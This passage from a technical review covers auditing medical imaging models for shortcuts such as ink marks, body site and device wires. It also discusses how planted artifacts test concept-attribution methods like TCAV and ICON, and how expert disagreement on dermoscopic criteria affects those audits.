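This test supports the ranking because the researchers made the prediction first and then changed only the dots. It has several weaknesses, though:

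- The generated pictures showed skin without any lesion, so the test does not show how much ink would change the score for a real mole or melanoma.
- The dots had the same colour on both skin tones and would stand out more on light skin. That cannot explain why their effect on light skin disappeared when examples were added, but it makes the sizes of the effects hard to compare between groups.
- There were no dots of another colour for comparison, so the model might have responded to any conspicuous spots.

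The result also explains only part of the original puzzle. If ink is a useful clue to malignancy in DDI, a model that stops using it for light skin could become less accurate on those images. But ink affected the scores for dark skin both with and without examples, so it does not explain why performance on dark skin improved. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may be distributed differently among the examples of light and dark skin, but they did not test this, as they could have by using examples without ink. Their suggestion also does not easily explain the results for GPT-4o, whose performance shifted in the same direction whichever skin tones the examples showed.

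### Faces, scalps and wires

In the larger OpenFlamingo-4B, several concepts that lowered the probability of "malignant" seemed to concern the body part shown. "Collar", "neck" and "teeth" were associated with photographs of faces and necks. "Hair" was associated with scalps more than with hair in general, so this name was misleading too.

The researchers tested both ideas with generated pictures of light skin. The "malignant" score was significantly lower when the background was a face or a scalp than when it was plain skin. They describe this as a lower score for identical lesions, but according to their methods section, the pictures contained no lesions. It is therefore uncertain whether the model would miss a real cancer on the scalp. The lower scores are still worrying because the face and scalp get a lot of sun and are common places for skin cancer.

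Body site is difficult to audit with methods other than VCR, which requires only a word that happens to match it. Like overall brightness, body site is spread across the whole photograph, so saliency maps are little help, and counterfactual image generators struggle to change so many pixels reversibly.

The team also applied VCR to 400 chest radiographs, half normal and half abnormal, from CheXpert, a large public collection. They asked OpenFlamingo-4B which images were normal and which were abnormal, and tested about 10,000 words as concepts. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and its highest-scoring images showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut because the devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

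That judgement depends partly on the question. A pacemaker is evidence of a heart problem, so a radiologist asked whether a radiograph is "normal" might reasonably mention it, but it would be much weaker evidence of pneumonia. The researchers also did not add or remove wires to confirm the effect, so it is less well supported than the effect of ink.

OpenFlamingo dates from 2023, and by late 2026 its small models are far behind the commercial ones. The audit shows that a multimodal model's shortcuts can vary with the prompt and the patient's skin tone, but it does not show that current models use ink this way. Researchers could repeat the dot experiment on current models, because comparing answers before and after an edit does not require gradients.

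### Auditing commercial models through their answers

Accuracy on medical image questions is weak evidence that a model used the image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to open models in 13 configurations. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the image and 54.0% without it. The models could often find the answer from the patient's history or the wording of the options.

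Extra information can also mislead. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) reports that even a mild suggestion of the wrong diagnosis made GPT-4 and other models of that generation less accurate on images. Even accurate information does not always help. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) reports that adding details such as age, body site and symptoms to 78 skin cases raised agreement with dermatologists on all four measures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it on all four for Gemini 3 Flash.

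In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on three leading models from autumn 2026. They chose 40 conditions that can affect both the chest and the outside of the body. For each, they paired a real chest radiograph with two generated photographs of the same imaginary person. One photograph showed a sign of the disease, such as crusted chickenpox blisters, and the other something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne. Physicians reviewed every case.

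The models had to describe only what was visible in the photograph. The table gives the share of the unrelated photographs in which each model reported a clinically significant abnormality that was not there.

| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

The photograph was identical in both columns, so the difference must come from adding the radiograph. The increase was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-6 Astra but not for Gemini. The invented findings also tended to fit the disease that the radiograph suggested. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, when given only the photograph, but called it bruising when the photograph came with a radiograph suggesting an injury.

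Among photographs that did show the disease, Claude Fable 5.1 missed a significant abnormality in 27.5% when it saw the photograph alone and in 12.5% when it also had the radiograph. Results on the unrelated photographs suggest that some of this improvement came from guessing what ought to be there rather than from reading the skin better.

The experiment did not include a normal radiograph as a control, so some of the extra errors could come from giving the model a second image of any kind. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the answers against a description of each photograph. Banerjee and colleagues recommend that clinicians help judge the answers in future work.

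An auditor can also remove the evidence from an image and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested nine commercial models this way on colonoscopy images, chest radiographs, breast ultrasound, and brain and body scans, but not on skin images. An image-editing tool erased the lesion from each of 219 images and filled the gap with plausible tissue. In a control version, the tool made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

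The models still reported the erased lesion in 41% to 62% of the images. Removing it did change their answers, though. They denied the finding or referred the case 27 to 47 percentage points more often than after the control edit.

The high rate of false reports is less certain, because the erasure may have been incomplete. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Their readings supported the erasure only in colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. The rate of false reports also varied with the editing tool. On a subset of 125 images, Gemini 4 Argon reported 32.8% of the lesions erased with one tool but 8.8% of those erased with another, whose smooth patches it identified as edits. An auditor who used only the second tool would have concluded that the model's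 reports depended much more on the lesion.

Multimodal models can also name the criteria behind a diagnosis, but they still need auditing because they may describe features that aren't in the image. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, for a diagnosis. It gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma. In one example, it diagnosed the covered lesion and described features that were not visible.

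When the researchers asked the model to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72% of the covered lesions, up from 12%. The prompt also improved accuracy on uncovered images, so describing the features may have helped the model use the image, rather than just made it more cautious. The description is still generated text, so an auditor would have to alter the named features in the image to find out whether the diagnosis depends on them.

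## Planted artifacts: testing whether the audits are right

Audits are hard to check because nobody knows what a real model relies on. If one audit finds that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers in the images and another does not, researchers can't tell which is right from the classifier's accuracy. They can create a case with a known answer by planting an artifact in the training images. They choose how often the artifact appears with the disease, train a model and check whether an audit finds it. They can also audit a model that never saw the artifact. If the artifact still gets a high score, it is probably a false alarm.

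Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags in hand radiographs, and the MONET team planted correlations between skin concepts and malignancy. Boland and colleagues added random noise and small squares to skin images and chest radiographs, although their aim was to test a way of preventing shortcuts. In *ICON decomposition* (2026), Rane, Simnacher and colleagues used planted artifacts to compare several audit methods, including one of their own.

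### Encoding a concept and relying on it

A layer can encode a concept without the model using it for the diagnosis. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a concept from a layer's activations, tests only whether the layer encodes the concept. Rane and colleagues cite work in which erasing a property from a model's activations often left its predictions unchanged.

TCAV is meant to measure how much a model relies on a concept, but a concept the model doesn't use can still score high if its CAV is entangled with the CAV of a concept the model does use.

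### A microscope lens and a timestamp

Rane and colleagues removed the 795 ISIC 2019 images that already contained a microscope-lens artifact. They inserted an artificial lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in 10-point steps, and trained a standard network on each version. To measure reliance on the lens, they compared each model's accuracy on clean test images with its accuracy on test images where the lens was added at the same rate as in training. Accuracy was higher with the lens by 0.2 percentage points for the model trained at 10% and by 7.0 points for the model trained at 90%.

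They audited the models with their own method, ICON, and with three others: a linear probe, TCAV and a variant of TCAV. The variant computes the CAV as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. It follows *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which argues that a boundary can separate images well while its CAV points in the wrong direction. For each method, the researchers rescaled the scores to add up to 100% across nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, so an equal share would be 5.6%.

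ICON detected the shortcut. On the same test images, its score for the lens in the final output rose from about 0% for the clean model to 43% across the ten models. The researchers then checked for false alarms by auditing models for artifacts that never appeared in their training images.

| | Lens, in the clean model | Timestamp, in the model trained with the lens at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation varied in the auditing dataset | Lens with melanoma, 0.30 to 0.94 | Timestamp with lens, 0.32 to 0.95 |
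| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear probe | Rose to as much as 12% | Rose with the correlation |
| TCAV | High and unsteady | 0.5% to 11% |
| TCAV with difference of averages | High and unsteady | About 9% |

The probe gives a false alarm because activations that encode melanoma also predict the lens when nearly every melanoma in the auditing dataset has one.

The early layers of both the clean model and the model trained at 40% encoded the lens, since it was visible in the images. It then faded from the later layers of the clean model but remained prominent up to the output in the other. Following a concept through the layers can therefore help an auditor tell whether a model relies on the concept or only encodes it.

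But the expected score of zero is an assumption. An unfamiliar object can change a model's predictions even if the model never learned to use it, as Nauta and colleagues found when they pasted colour charts into skin images. Rane and colleagues did not report whether adding the lens changed the clean model's predictions. If it did, a CAV score above zero could partly reflect a real sensitivity to the lens.

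### How ICON divides the variance

The variance of a layer's activations measures how much they differ from image to image. A probe or a CAV considers one concept at a time, but ICON divides the variance among all the concepts and the diagnosis together:

1. It finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts these patterns and searches again, stopping when a new pair would add very little. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
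2. Within each mix, it ranks the concepts by weight. It credits the top concept with all the variance that concept can explain, and each later concept only with what it adds.

The variance left over is the unexplained share, $\sigma^2$. If $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share credited to concept or diagnosis $c_k$, then

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Suppose the lens and the timestamp have a correlation of 0.8, and a layer's activations follow a single pattern that has a correlation of 0.9 with the lens. The timestamp doesn't affect the activations, but because it is correlated with the lens, it has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the pattern. Considered separately, the lens explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance and the timestamp explains 0.72² = 52%, which add up to more than 100%. ICON attributes 81% to the lens and none to the timestamp, because the timestamp adds no information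 once the lens is known. The remaining 19% is unexplained.

Giving shared variance to the strongest concept is a convention, and it can hide a shortcut. Suppose the pattern is instead 0.5 times the lens plus 0.4 times the timestamp plus noise, with every quantity scaled to a variance of 1. The two artifacts together explain 73% of the variance. ICON attributes 67 of those percentage points to the lens and only 6 to the timestamp, although the layer responds to them almost equally.

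A correlation with the diagnosis can hide a shortcut in the same way. If nearly every melanoma image in the auditing dataset contains a ruler, a classifier that relies on rulers may look like one that recognises melanoma. Rane and colleagues tested whether ICON could detect the lens only on images where the correlation between the lens and melanoma was 0.30. They used stronger correlations only to look for false alarms, so the skin experiment does not show whether ICON would still find a real shortcut when the correlation is stronger. An auditor would do better to choose images in which the suspected shortcut and the disease are only weakly correlated.

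ICON also depends on the list of concepts and assumes that the layer encodes them linearly. A large unexplained share can mean that a concept is missing from the list or that the layer encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, and ICON cannot show which. In the skin models, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in the hidden layers. In the output, it was about 55% for the clean model and 42% for the model trained at 40%. The 43% reported earlier for the lens is a share of the explained variance only.

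### Simulated images and brain scans

Rane and colleagues also tested whether ICON could rank many concepts correctly. They generated simple pictures of shapes and a pool of 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the pictures. Another 60 had no effect, but most or all of them were correlated with a concept that did. They trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true importance from how much a layer's activations changed when the concept changed.

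They compared ICON with the probe, the two CAV scores and four standard measures from regression analysis. Marginal R² is the share of variance that a concept explains on its own. Partial R² is the share lost when the concept is removed from a formula containing all the others. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect recovery of the true importances and 1 means complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
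|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON's lead in the hidden layers came largely from avoiding false alarms. As the correlation between irrelevant and real concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for the irrelevant ones rose 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's rose by at most a fifth. In the last hidden layer, ICON needed about 250 images for a stable result, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs, because the true importances are shares of variance, unlike probe and CAV scores.

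The output is the most relevant layer for an audit of reliance, and the simpler partial R² did slightly better there. In the second-to-last hidden layer, 72% to 84% of the true importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the outcome, compared with 1% to 2% at the output. Even a perfect score for a hidden layer would therefore mostly measure which concepts the layer encodes.

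The researchers then audited two models trained on real brain scans. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the model on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop is good evidence for ICON's result because the retraining did not depend on ICON's assumptions.

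The other model predicted age. After age, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest, while ICON gave every concept except age less than 1%. The researchers tested whether the predictions were still linked to each concept after accounting for age and the other leading concepts. The link was significant for the three concepts that ICON had ranked just below age, but not for employment status or sex.

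### False alarms and instability in CAVs

*Explaining Explainability* shows a similar false alarm with synthetic images in which every red shape was a triangle. A network that had to detect striped triangles of any colour found all 2,374 of them in the test images, so it probably did not rely on redness. Yet "red" received a high TCAV score because its CAV was similar to the one for "triangle".

The result can also depend on the layer. For another class, the TCAV score for crosses suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In 23% of cases for the synthetic images and 14% for ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different direction for a concept's influence than the rest did.

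The same researchers audited a melanoma classifier using the criteria annotated in Derm7pt. When they built each CAV by comparing images that showed a criterion with random images, it classified new images with only 50–65% accuracy, compared with 80–90% for rulers and dark edges. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they replaced the random images with images that lacked the criterion. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was then most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, so the CAVs probably did not represent the criteria they were named after.

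Despite this, irregular criteria had high TCAV scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, whichever comparison images the researchers used. Agreement with medical knowledge is therefore weak evidence that an audit works. For rulers, the score suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, so the researchers could not tell from the audit whether the classifier used them.

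A concept's score also depends on which example images are used. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues warn that a concept might score 0.7 in one run, then score 0.5 or show no effect in the next. Averaging over runs helps, but they note that with a fixed number of example images, more runs leave fewer images for each CAV, making each one less reliable. Under their statistical model, a single CAV built from all the images, combined with their smooth score, can match the average of many runs without varying more.

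### Classifiers trained to detect one criterion

Unlike a timestamp, an atypical pigment network is not easy to add to an image. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers to detect a single criterion from the seven-point checklist, so they knew which criterion an audit should identify. They then compared TCAV with an audit based on an image generator that had an adjustable setting for each criterion. This second audit raises one setting and measures the change in a classifier's score.

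Their first test failed because of how they had built the classifier meant to detect a blue-white veil. Hardly any training images had a clear veil, and the images with the highest and lowest veil scores differed much more in their blood vessels and pigment networks than in the veil. The generator-based audit failed the test because it found that the classifier responded more to vessels and pigmentation than to the veil. TCAV passed only because its example images came from the same misleading veil scores.

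The researchers then paired training images that differed in one criterion but were similar in the other six. This gave them 16 classifiers for four criteria. The generator-based audit identified the right criterion for all 16, and their version of TCAV did so for 11. They also tried TCAV from Captum, a widely available software library, with its default settings on three classifiers, and it failed on all three.

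TCAV fails partly because, in two of the three network designs, its score can only be 1 or 0 at the last layers tested. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow those layers, so the gradient there is the same for every image, and the derivative along a CAV is positive for all images or for none. Rane and colleagues compared methods at the last two layers of their skin models, so the same problem may explain some of the instability they found.

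Regressing each classifier's output on the criteria visible in real images also identified all 16 targets. However, the pairing had removed most of the correlations between criteria that would normally mislead such a method, so the test may make regression look more reliable than it would be with those correlations present.

The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. In the generator-based audit, 13% of the individual tests on these classifiers still showed a significant positive effect. Under the rule used to judge the 16 classifiers, four of these 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors. Raising the generator's pigmentation setting also increased a separate model's score for blue-white veil more than its score for pigmentation, so an effect cannot be attributed to one criterion with certainty.

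### Whether the evidence on CAVs conflicts

Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They trained 48 skin-lesion models and found that their combined TCAV scores barely changed across three image collections. The studies differ, though, in the quantities they tested and the questions they addressed.

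| Study | Quantity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Janizek and colleagues | Average derivative along the CAV | Right direction for a misleading feature in 92% of trained models |
| Rane and colleagues | Distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, ignoring direction | High scores for artifacts absent from training |
| *Explaining Explainability* | TCAV score at each layer | False alarm for "red"; some layers disagree |
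| Rahman and colleagues | Whether the trained criterion has the highest TCAV score | Yes for 11 of 16 classifiers |
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | TCAV scores averaged over several criteria | Average difference of 0.022 between image collections |

These results are compatible because a method can find the right direction for a feature the model uses and still give a high score to one it ignores. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to the lens and another that responds to the timestamp, and only the lens unit affects the melanoma score. The gradient is then (1, 0) for every image. If timestamps usually accompany lenses in the auditing dataset, the timestamp's CAV might be (0.6, 0.8), which gives a derivative of 0.6. Every derivative is positive, so the TCAV score is 1 for both artifacts. The average derivative is 1 for the lens and 0.6 for the timestamp, which ranks them correctly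 but still wrongly suggests that the model uses the timestamp. Rane and colleagues did not include the average derivative in their comparison.

The stability that Schwinghammer and colleagues found is also compatible with the false alarms. They built every CAV from the same collection, Derm7pt, and changed only the images on which they calculated the derivatives, whereas Rane and colleagues also changed the images used to build the CAVs. Schwinghammer and colleagues also used a layer close to the output, and if only a weighted sum followed that layer, the score could not have changed between collections. A stable score can also be consistently wrong, and they had planted no artifact to check theirs against.

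### Checks for a sound audit

These experiments suggest several checks for anyone auditing a medical imaging model:

- Plant an artifact at several rates, retrain the model and confirm that the audit's score rises with measured reliance. An outside auditor who has only the finished model can do this with a similar network. The artifact should resemble the suspected shortcut, since success with a small square says little about a colour cast.
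- Audit a model that never saw the artifact, and measure whether adding the artifact changes its predictions.
- Repeat the audit on images where the concept is more and less strongly correlated with the disease. If the score follows the correlation while the model stays the same, it is not measuring reliance.
- Train networks of the same design on shuffled labels to see what scores arise by chance. At least 19 are needed for a result to reach the usual 5% threshold, one more than Rahman and colleagues had.
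- For a CAV, report its accuracy on new images and its similarity to the CAVs of related and opposite concepts. Repeat the audit with different examples and at several layers before the last, and report the size of the derivatives as well as their direction.
- Change the suspected feature in real images and measure the effect on the predictions, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. Where editing is impossible, as with a patient's sex, retrain on data in which the feature no longer predicts the diagnosis.

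## When experts disagree about the criteria

Researchers who add a timestamp to an image know that it is there, but they cannot be as sure that a lesion has an atypical pigment network. A biopsy can confirm a melanoma but not whether its network looked atypical. For most diagnostic criteria, the only evidence is an expert's opinion. An audit based on such opinions measures how a model responds to images that particular experts labelled as showing a sign, so the result might have been different with other experts.

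### Thirty-one features and twenty experts

In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues report the results of EASY (Expert Agreement Study on dermoscopY). Twenty-five specialists submitted images they considered clear examples of 31 features of moles and melanomas. Twenty experts with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience each then reviewed 248 of these images, eight for each feature, with five experts per image. The reviewers did not know the diagnosis and received no definitions, so each used the terms in their own way.

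A specialist had already judged every image an unmistakable example, which favoured agreement, but agreement still varied widely. The table covers some of the features linked to melanoma, most of which correspond to criteria on the seven-point checklist. Agreement is the share of pairs of experts who gave the same answer about the feature the image was chosen to show.

| Feature | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC |
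|---|---|---|---|
| Peppering (grey specks, a sign of regression) | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Irregular blotch | 86% | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Irregular globules | 82% | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Blue-white veil | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Atypical pigment network | 70% | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Irregular dots | 60% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Pseudopods (finger-like projections at the edge) | 54% | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Blood vessels of several shapes | 54% | −0.04 | 0.18 |
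| Broadened pigment network | 38% | −0.29 | −0.19 |

Most of the kappas are close to zero or negative, as they would be if the experts had guessed. The values are this low because of how the researchers chose the images. Judging from the published figures, experts answered "yes" about 90% of the time when an image was meant to show a blue-white veil. Two people who said "yes" at random that often would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the images. The experts agreed on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. Under Gwet's AC, an alternative measure, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76.

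Liopyris and colleagues used the second measure, which is more sensible here. They found excellent agreement (above 0.75) for eight of the 31 features, seven of them specific to melanoma. But a high value shows only that experts recognise a textbook veil. Because the images were chosen to show a veil, they can't be used to measure how often experts report one that is absent.

Experts often agreed on the structure but not on its type. When the researchers merged similar features, every pair of experts agreed that a pigment network was present, but they agreed much less on whether it was atypical, broadened or delicate. In 92 comparisons, one expert marked an area as atypical network and another marked much of the same area as typical. An atypical network suggests melanoma, while a typical one suggests a harmless mole. An auditor who tested only for "network" could get very reliable labels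 but would lose the distinction that matters for the diagnosis.

The experts also marked where they saw each feature, on images divided into about 1,000 small patches. All five experts marked only 11% of the patches that any of them marked as blue-white veil in the veil images. They all agreed on 3% of the patches marked for an atypical network, and on none for ten features. An audit that compares a saliency map with one expert's outline could therefore give a different result with another's.

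In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues used the same 248 images but merged the features into six broad groups. They calculated kappa across all the images, including those without the feature, so these values are easier to interpret. The median kappa between two EASY experts ranged from 0.30 for dots to 0.77 for blood vessels.

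Users of a phone app did about as well, with medians from 0.39 for globules to 0.80 for vessels. But half of the users who gave their occupation were physicians or medical students, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than 83% of the check images right.

### Agreement on the diagnosis but not on the signs

Doctors can reach the same diagnosis while reporting different signs. Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis*, asked four dermatologists to check 204 images for seven signs used to diagnose or rule out this cancer. The dermatologists agreed closely on the diagnosis, with a kappa of about 0.91. But each pair gave the same answers for all seven signs in an average of only 128 images. One of the four differed markedly from the others. The researchers suggest that dermatologists who have already found clear signs of the cancer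 may miss subtler ones that the diagnosis does not require. If so, a sign that a dermatologist left unmarked may still be present.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured disagreement over diabetic retinopathy. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, each specialist alone had found only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, with a specificity of about 99%. Three general ophthalmologists each found 75% to 76% of these cases.

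The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed these and recorded the likely reason for each.

| Reason for the difference | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 |
| Lesion or image artifact | 39 |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage | 30 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 |
| Haemorrhage or no haemorrhage | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

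The choice between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage can decide whether an eye is graded mild or moderate. The artifacts are a more serious problem for an audit. Dust and lens defects can look like microaneurysms, and they recur across many photographs. In 33 of the 39 artifact cases, the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade, as they would if they had mistaken an artifact for a lesion. If graders label dust as microaneurysms, a model that has learned to detect the dust on a particular camera will appear to be using a diagnostic criterion.

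Koh and colleagues used knee labels that record only one radiologist's reading of each knee, so the labels cannot be used to measure how much experts agree about bone spurs.

### How label errors distort an audit

Suppose a sign is truly present in 60% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions, and that raters have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% for the sign. They will report it in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of melanomas and in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of benign lesions. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. In general,

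$$\text{observed gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

The same errors make a model seem to rely less on the sign. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to its melanoma score whenever the sign is present. Of the melanomas that raters labelled as having the sign, 86% (48 of 56) have it, as do 27% (12 of 44) of those labelled as lacking it. The average scores of the two groups therefore differ by 0.4 × (0.86 − 0.27), or about 0.23. Among benign lesions, where the sign is rarer, the same calculation gives about 0.18. An auditor might conclude that the model relies more on the sign in melanomas than in benign lesions, although the sign adds 0.4 to the score in both.

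Experts rarely disagree about whether an image contains a ruler. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to its score for a ruler and the same amount for a diagnostic criterion that experts label inconsistently. A comparison of labelled images would show nearly the full 0.4 for the ruler but less for the criterion. The model would seem to rely more on the ruler, a shortcut, than on the criterion, only because the ruler is easier to label. This difference in labelling may partly explain why, in *Explaining Explainability*, concept activation vectors for rulers classified new images much more accurately than those for melanoma criteria.

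Noisy labels hid an effect in a study by Krause and colleagues, who trained models on photographs of increasing resolution. Higher resolution should help models detect microaneurysms, which may occupy a pixel or less in a small image. When they scored the models against the specialists' majority grades, higher resolution improved the detection of mild or worse disease by less than 1%. Against the consensus grades, it raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984.

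Label errors can also exaggerate a difference if raters make different mistakes in the two groups. Suppose raters know the diagnosis and look harder for the sign in melanomas. Their sensitivity might be 90% and their specificity 70% in melanomas, compared with 70% and 90% in benign lesions. If the sign is truly present in 60% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions, they would report it in 66% and 22%, which widens the gap from 40 points to 44.

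Some evidence suggests that annotation is less consistent for malignant lesions even without this effect. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, compared 5,111 outlines that 15 annotators had drawn or approved on 2,394 dermoscopic images. On a scale where 1 means identical outlines, average agreement was 0.75 for malignant lesions and 0.79 for benign ones, a small but statistically significant difference. These results concern outlines, though, and raters' errors on a sign such as a blue-white veil could follow a different pattern.

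### Images that experts and models both get wrong

When a model often fails on a group of images, it may be relying on a shortcut, or the images may simply be hard to diagnose. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on the ISIC 2019 images and tested each network on images it had not trained on. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If the errors had been unrelated, they would have expected between zero and three shared errors.

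Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the images that all five networks had got wrong and 80 that all five had got right. They did not see the true diagnoses.

| Dermatologists' performance | Networks all wrong | Networks all right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers matching the true diagnosis | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Kappa with the true diagnosis | 0.08 | 0.61 |
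| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 53% | 90% |
| Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma | 0% | 62.5% |

Wrong labels probably do not explain the drop. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the diagnosis for 254 of the difficult images, and a laboratory had confirmed 245 of those. The comparison with the control images exaggerates how unusual the difficult images are, because the control images were easy for every network. A random sample of the collection would probably have fallen in between.

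Poor image quality explains part of the result. The paper's abstract calls it a primary driver, but the conclusion says it only partially explains the errors and their cause remains an open question. The conclusion fits the data better, because the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor.

Given these results, a model's errors are weak evidence that it relies on a shortcut. For example, hair can cover a lesion's border and pattern, so a dermatologist and a model that uses no shortcut may both do worse on hairy skin. MA-MONET, which lists the concepts that accompany a model's errors, could rank hair highly even if the model had never learned to associate hair with any diagnosis. The evidence on chest drains has the same problem, since untreated cases, which have no drain, can be harder to see.

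But a model may still be using a shortcut when it makes the same error as experts. The five networks learned from the same images, so they could all have learned the same shortcut. Shortcuts may also cause most of their errors on ambiguous images. If a ruler adds 0.05 to a melanoma score and the cut-off is 0.5, a mole that would otherwise score 0.2 is still classified correctly, while one that would score 0.48 becomes a false alarm. Dermatologists are also likely to find the second mole more difficult.

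An auditor can test whether errors come from a shortcut, ambiguous images, or both by asking experts to diagnose the misclassified images blind, then removing the suspected shortcut from the same images and rerunning the model. If the experts diagnose an image correctly and the model's answer changes after the edit, a shortcut is the likely cause. If the experts fail and the model's answer stays the same, the image probably contains too little evidence for anyone to diagnose it. If the experts fail and the model's answer changes, the image is ambiguous and the model is also using the shortcut.

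### Ways to handle disagreement

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. If three raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In the earlier example, the observed gap would rise from 24 points to 32, and with five raters it would reach 35. Accepting a sign if either of two raters reports it would leave the gap at 24 points, because sensitivity would rise to 96% but specificity would fall to 64%.

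Voting works less well when raters tend to miss the same thing. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the majority of specialists found 88% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, more than any one specialist did alone. But the majority graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. Microaneurysms are the only abnormality in mild disease, so the majority evidently missed many of them.

In adjudication, experts discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus. These discussions changed 113 of the 1,813 majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. They also exposed gaps in the definitions, which didn't specify, for example, how many haemorrhages separate moderate from severe disease when a photograph shows only part of the retina. The specialists agreed on more precise rules, and said afterwards that they had been more exact than in everyday practice.

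The specialists reviewed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so if all three overlooked the same microaneurysm, the photograph kept its wrong grade and counted as correct for each of them. Their true sensitivity may therefore be lower than the published figures. Adjudication is also slow, but a small adjudicated set can be enough to test a model. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 photographs to tune a model they trained on more than 1.6 million others.

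Expectation maximisation, a statistical alternative to voting, estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It starts with a guess about which signs are present, uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses those rates to update the guess, and repeats. With only four raters, it gave the same labels as a majority vote in 200 of the 204 basal cell carcinoma images, so using the simpler method made little difference.

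Soft labels preserve disagreement among experts. If three of five experts report a veil, the image gets a label of 0.6, so an audit can give it less weight than an image on which all five agree. Abhishek and colleagues tested a related idea by training networks to predict both the diagnosis and how closely annotators' outlines of a lesion would match. This raised balanced accuracy by an average of 4.2% across three network designs and five collections. This suggests that disagreement contains useful information about a lesion, but the experiment did not test whether soft labels make an audit more accurate. Outlines drawn with the same software tool also tended to match better, so the networks may also have learned something about how people annotated the images.

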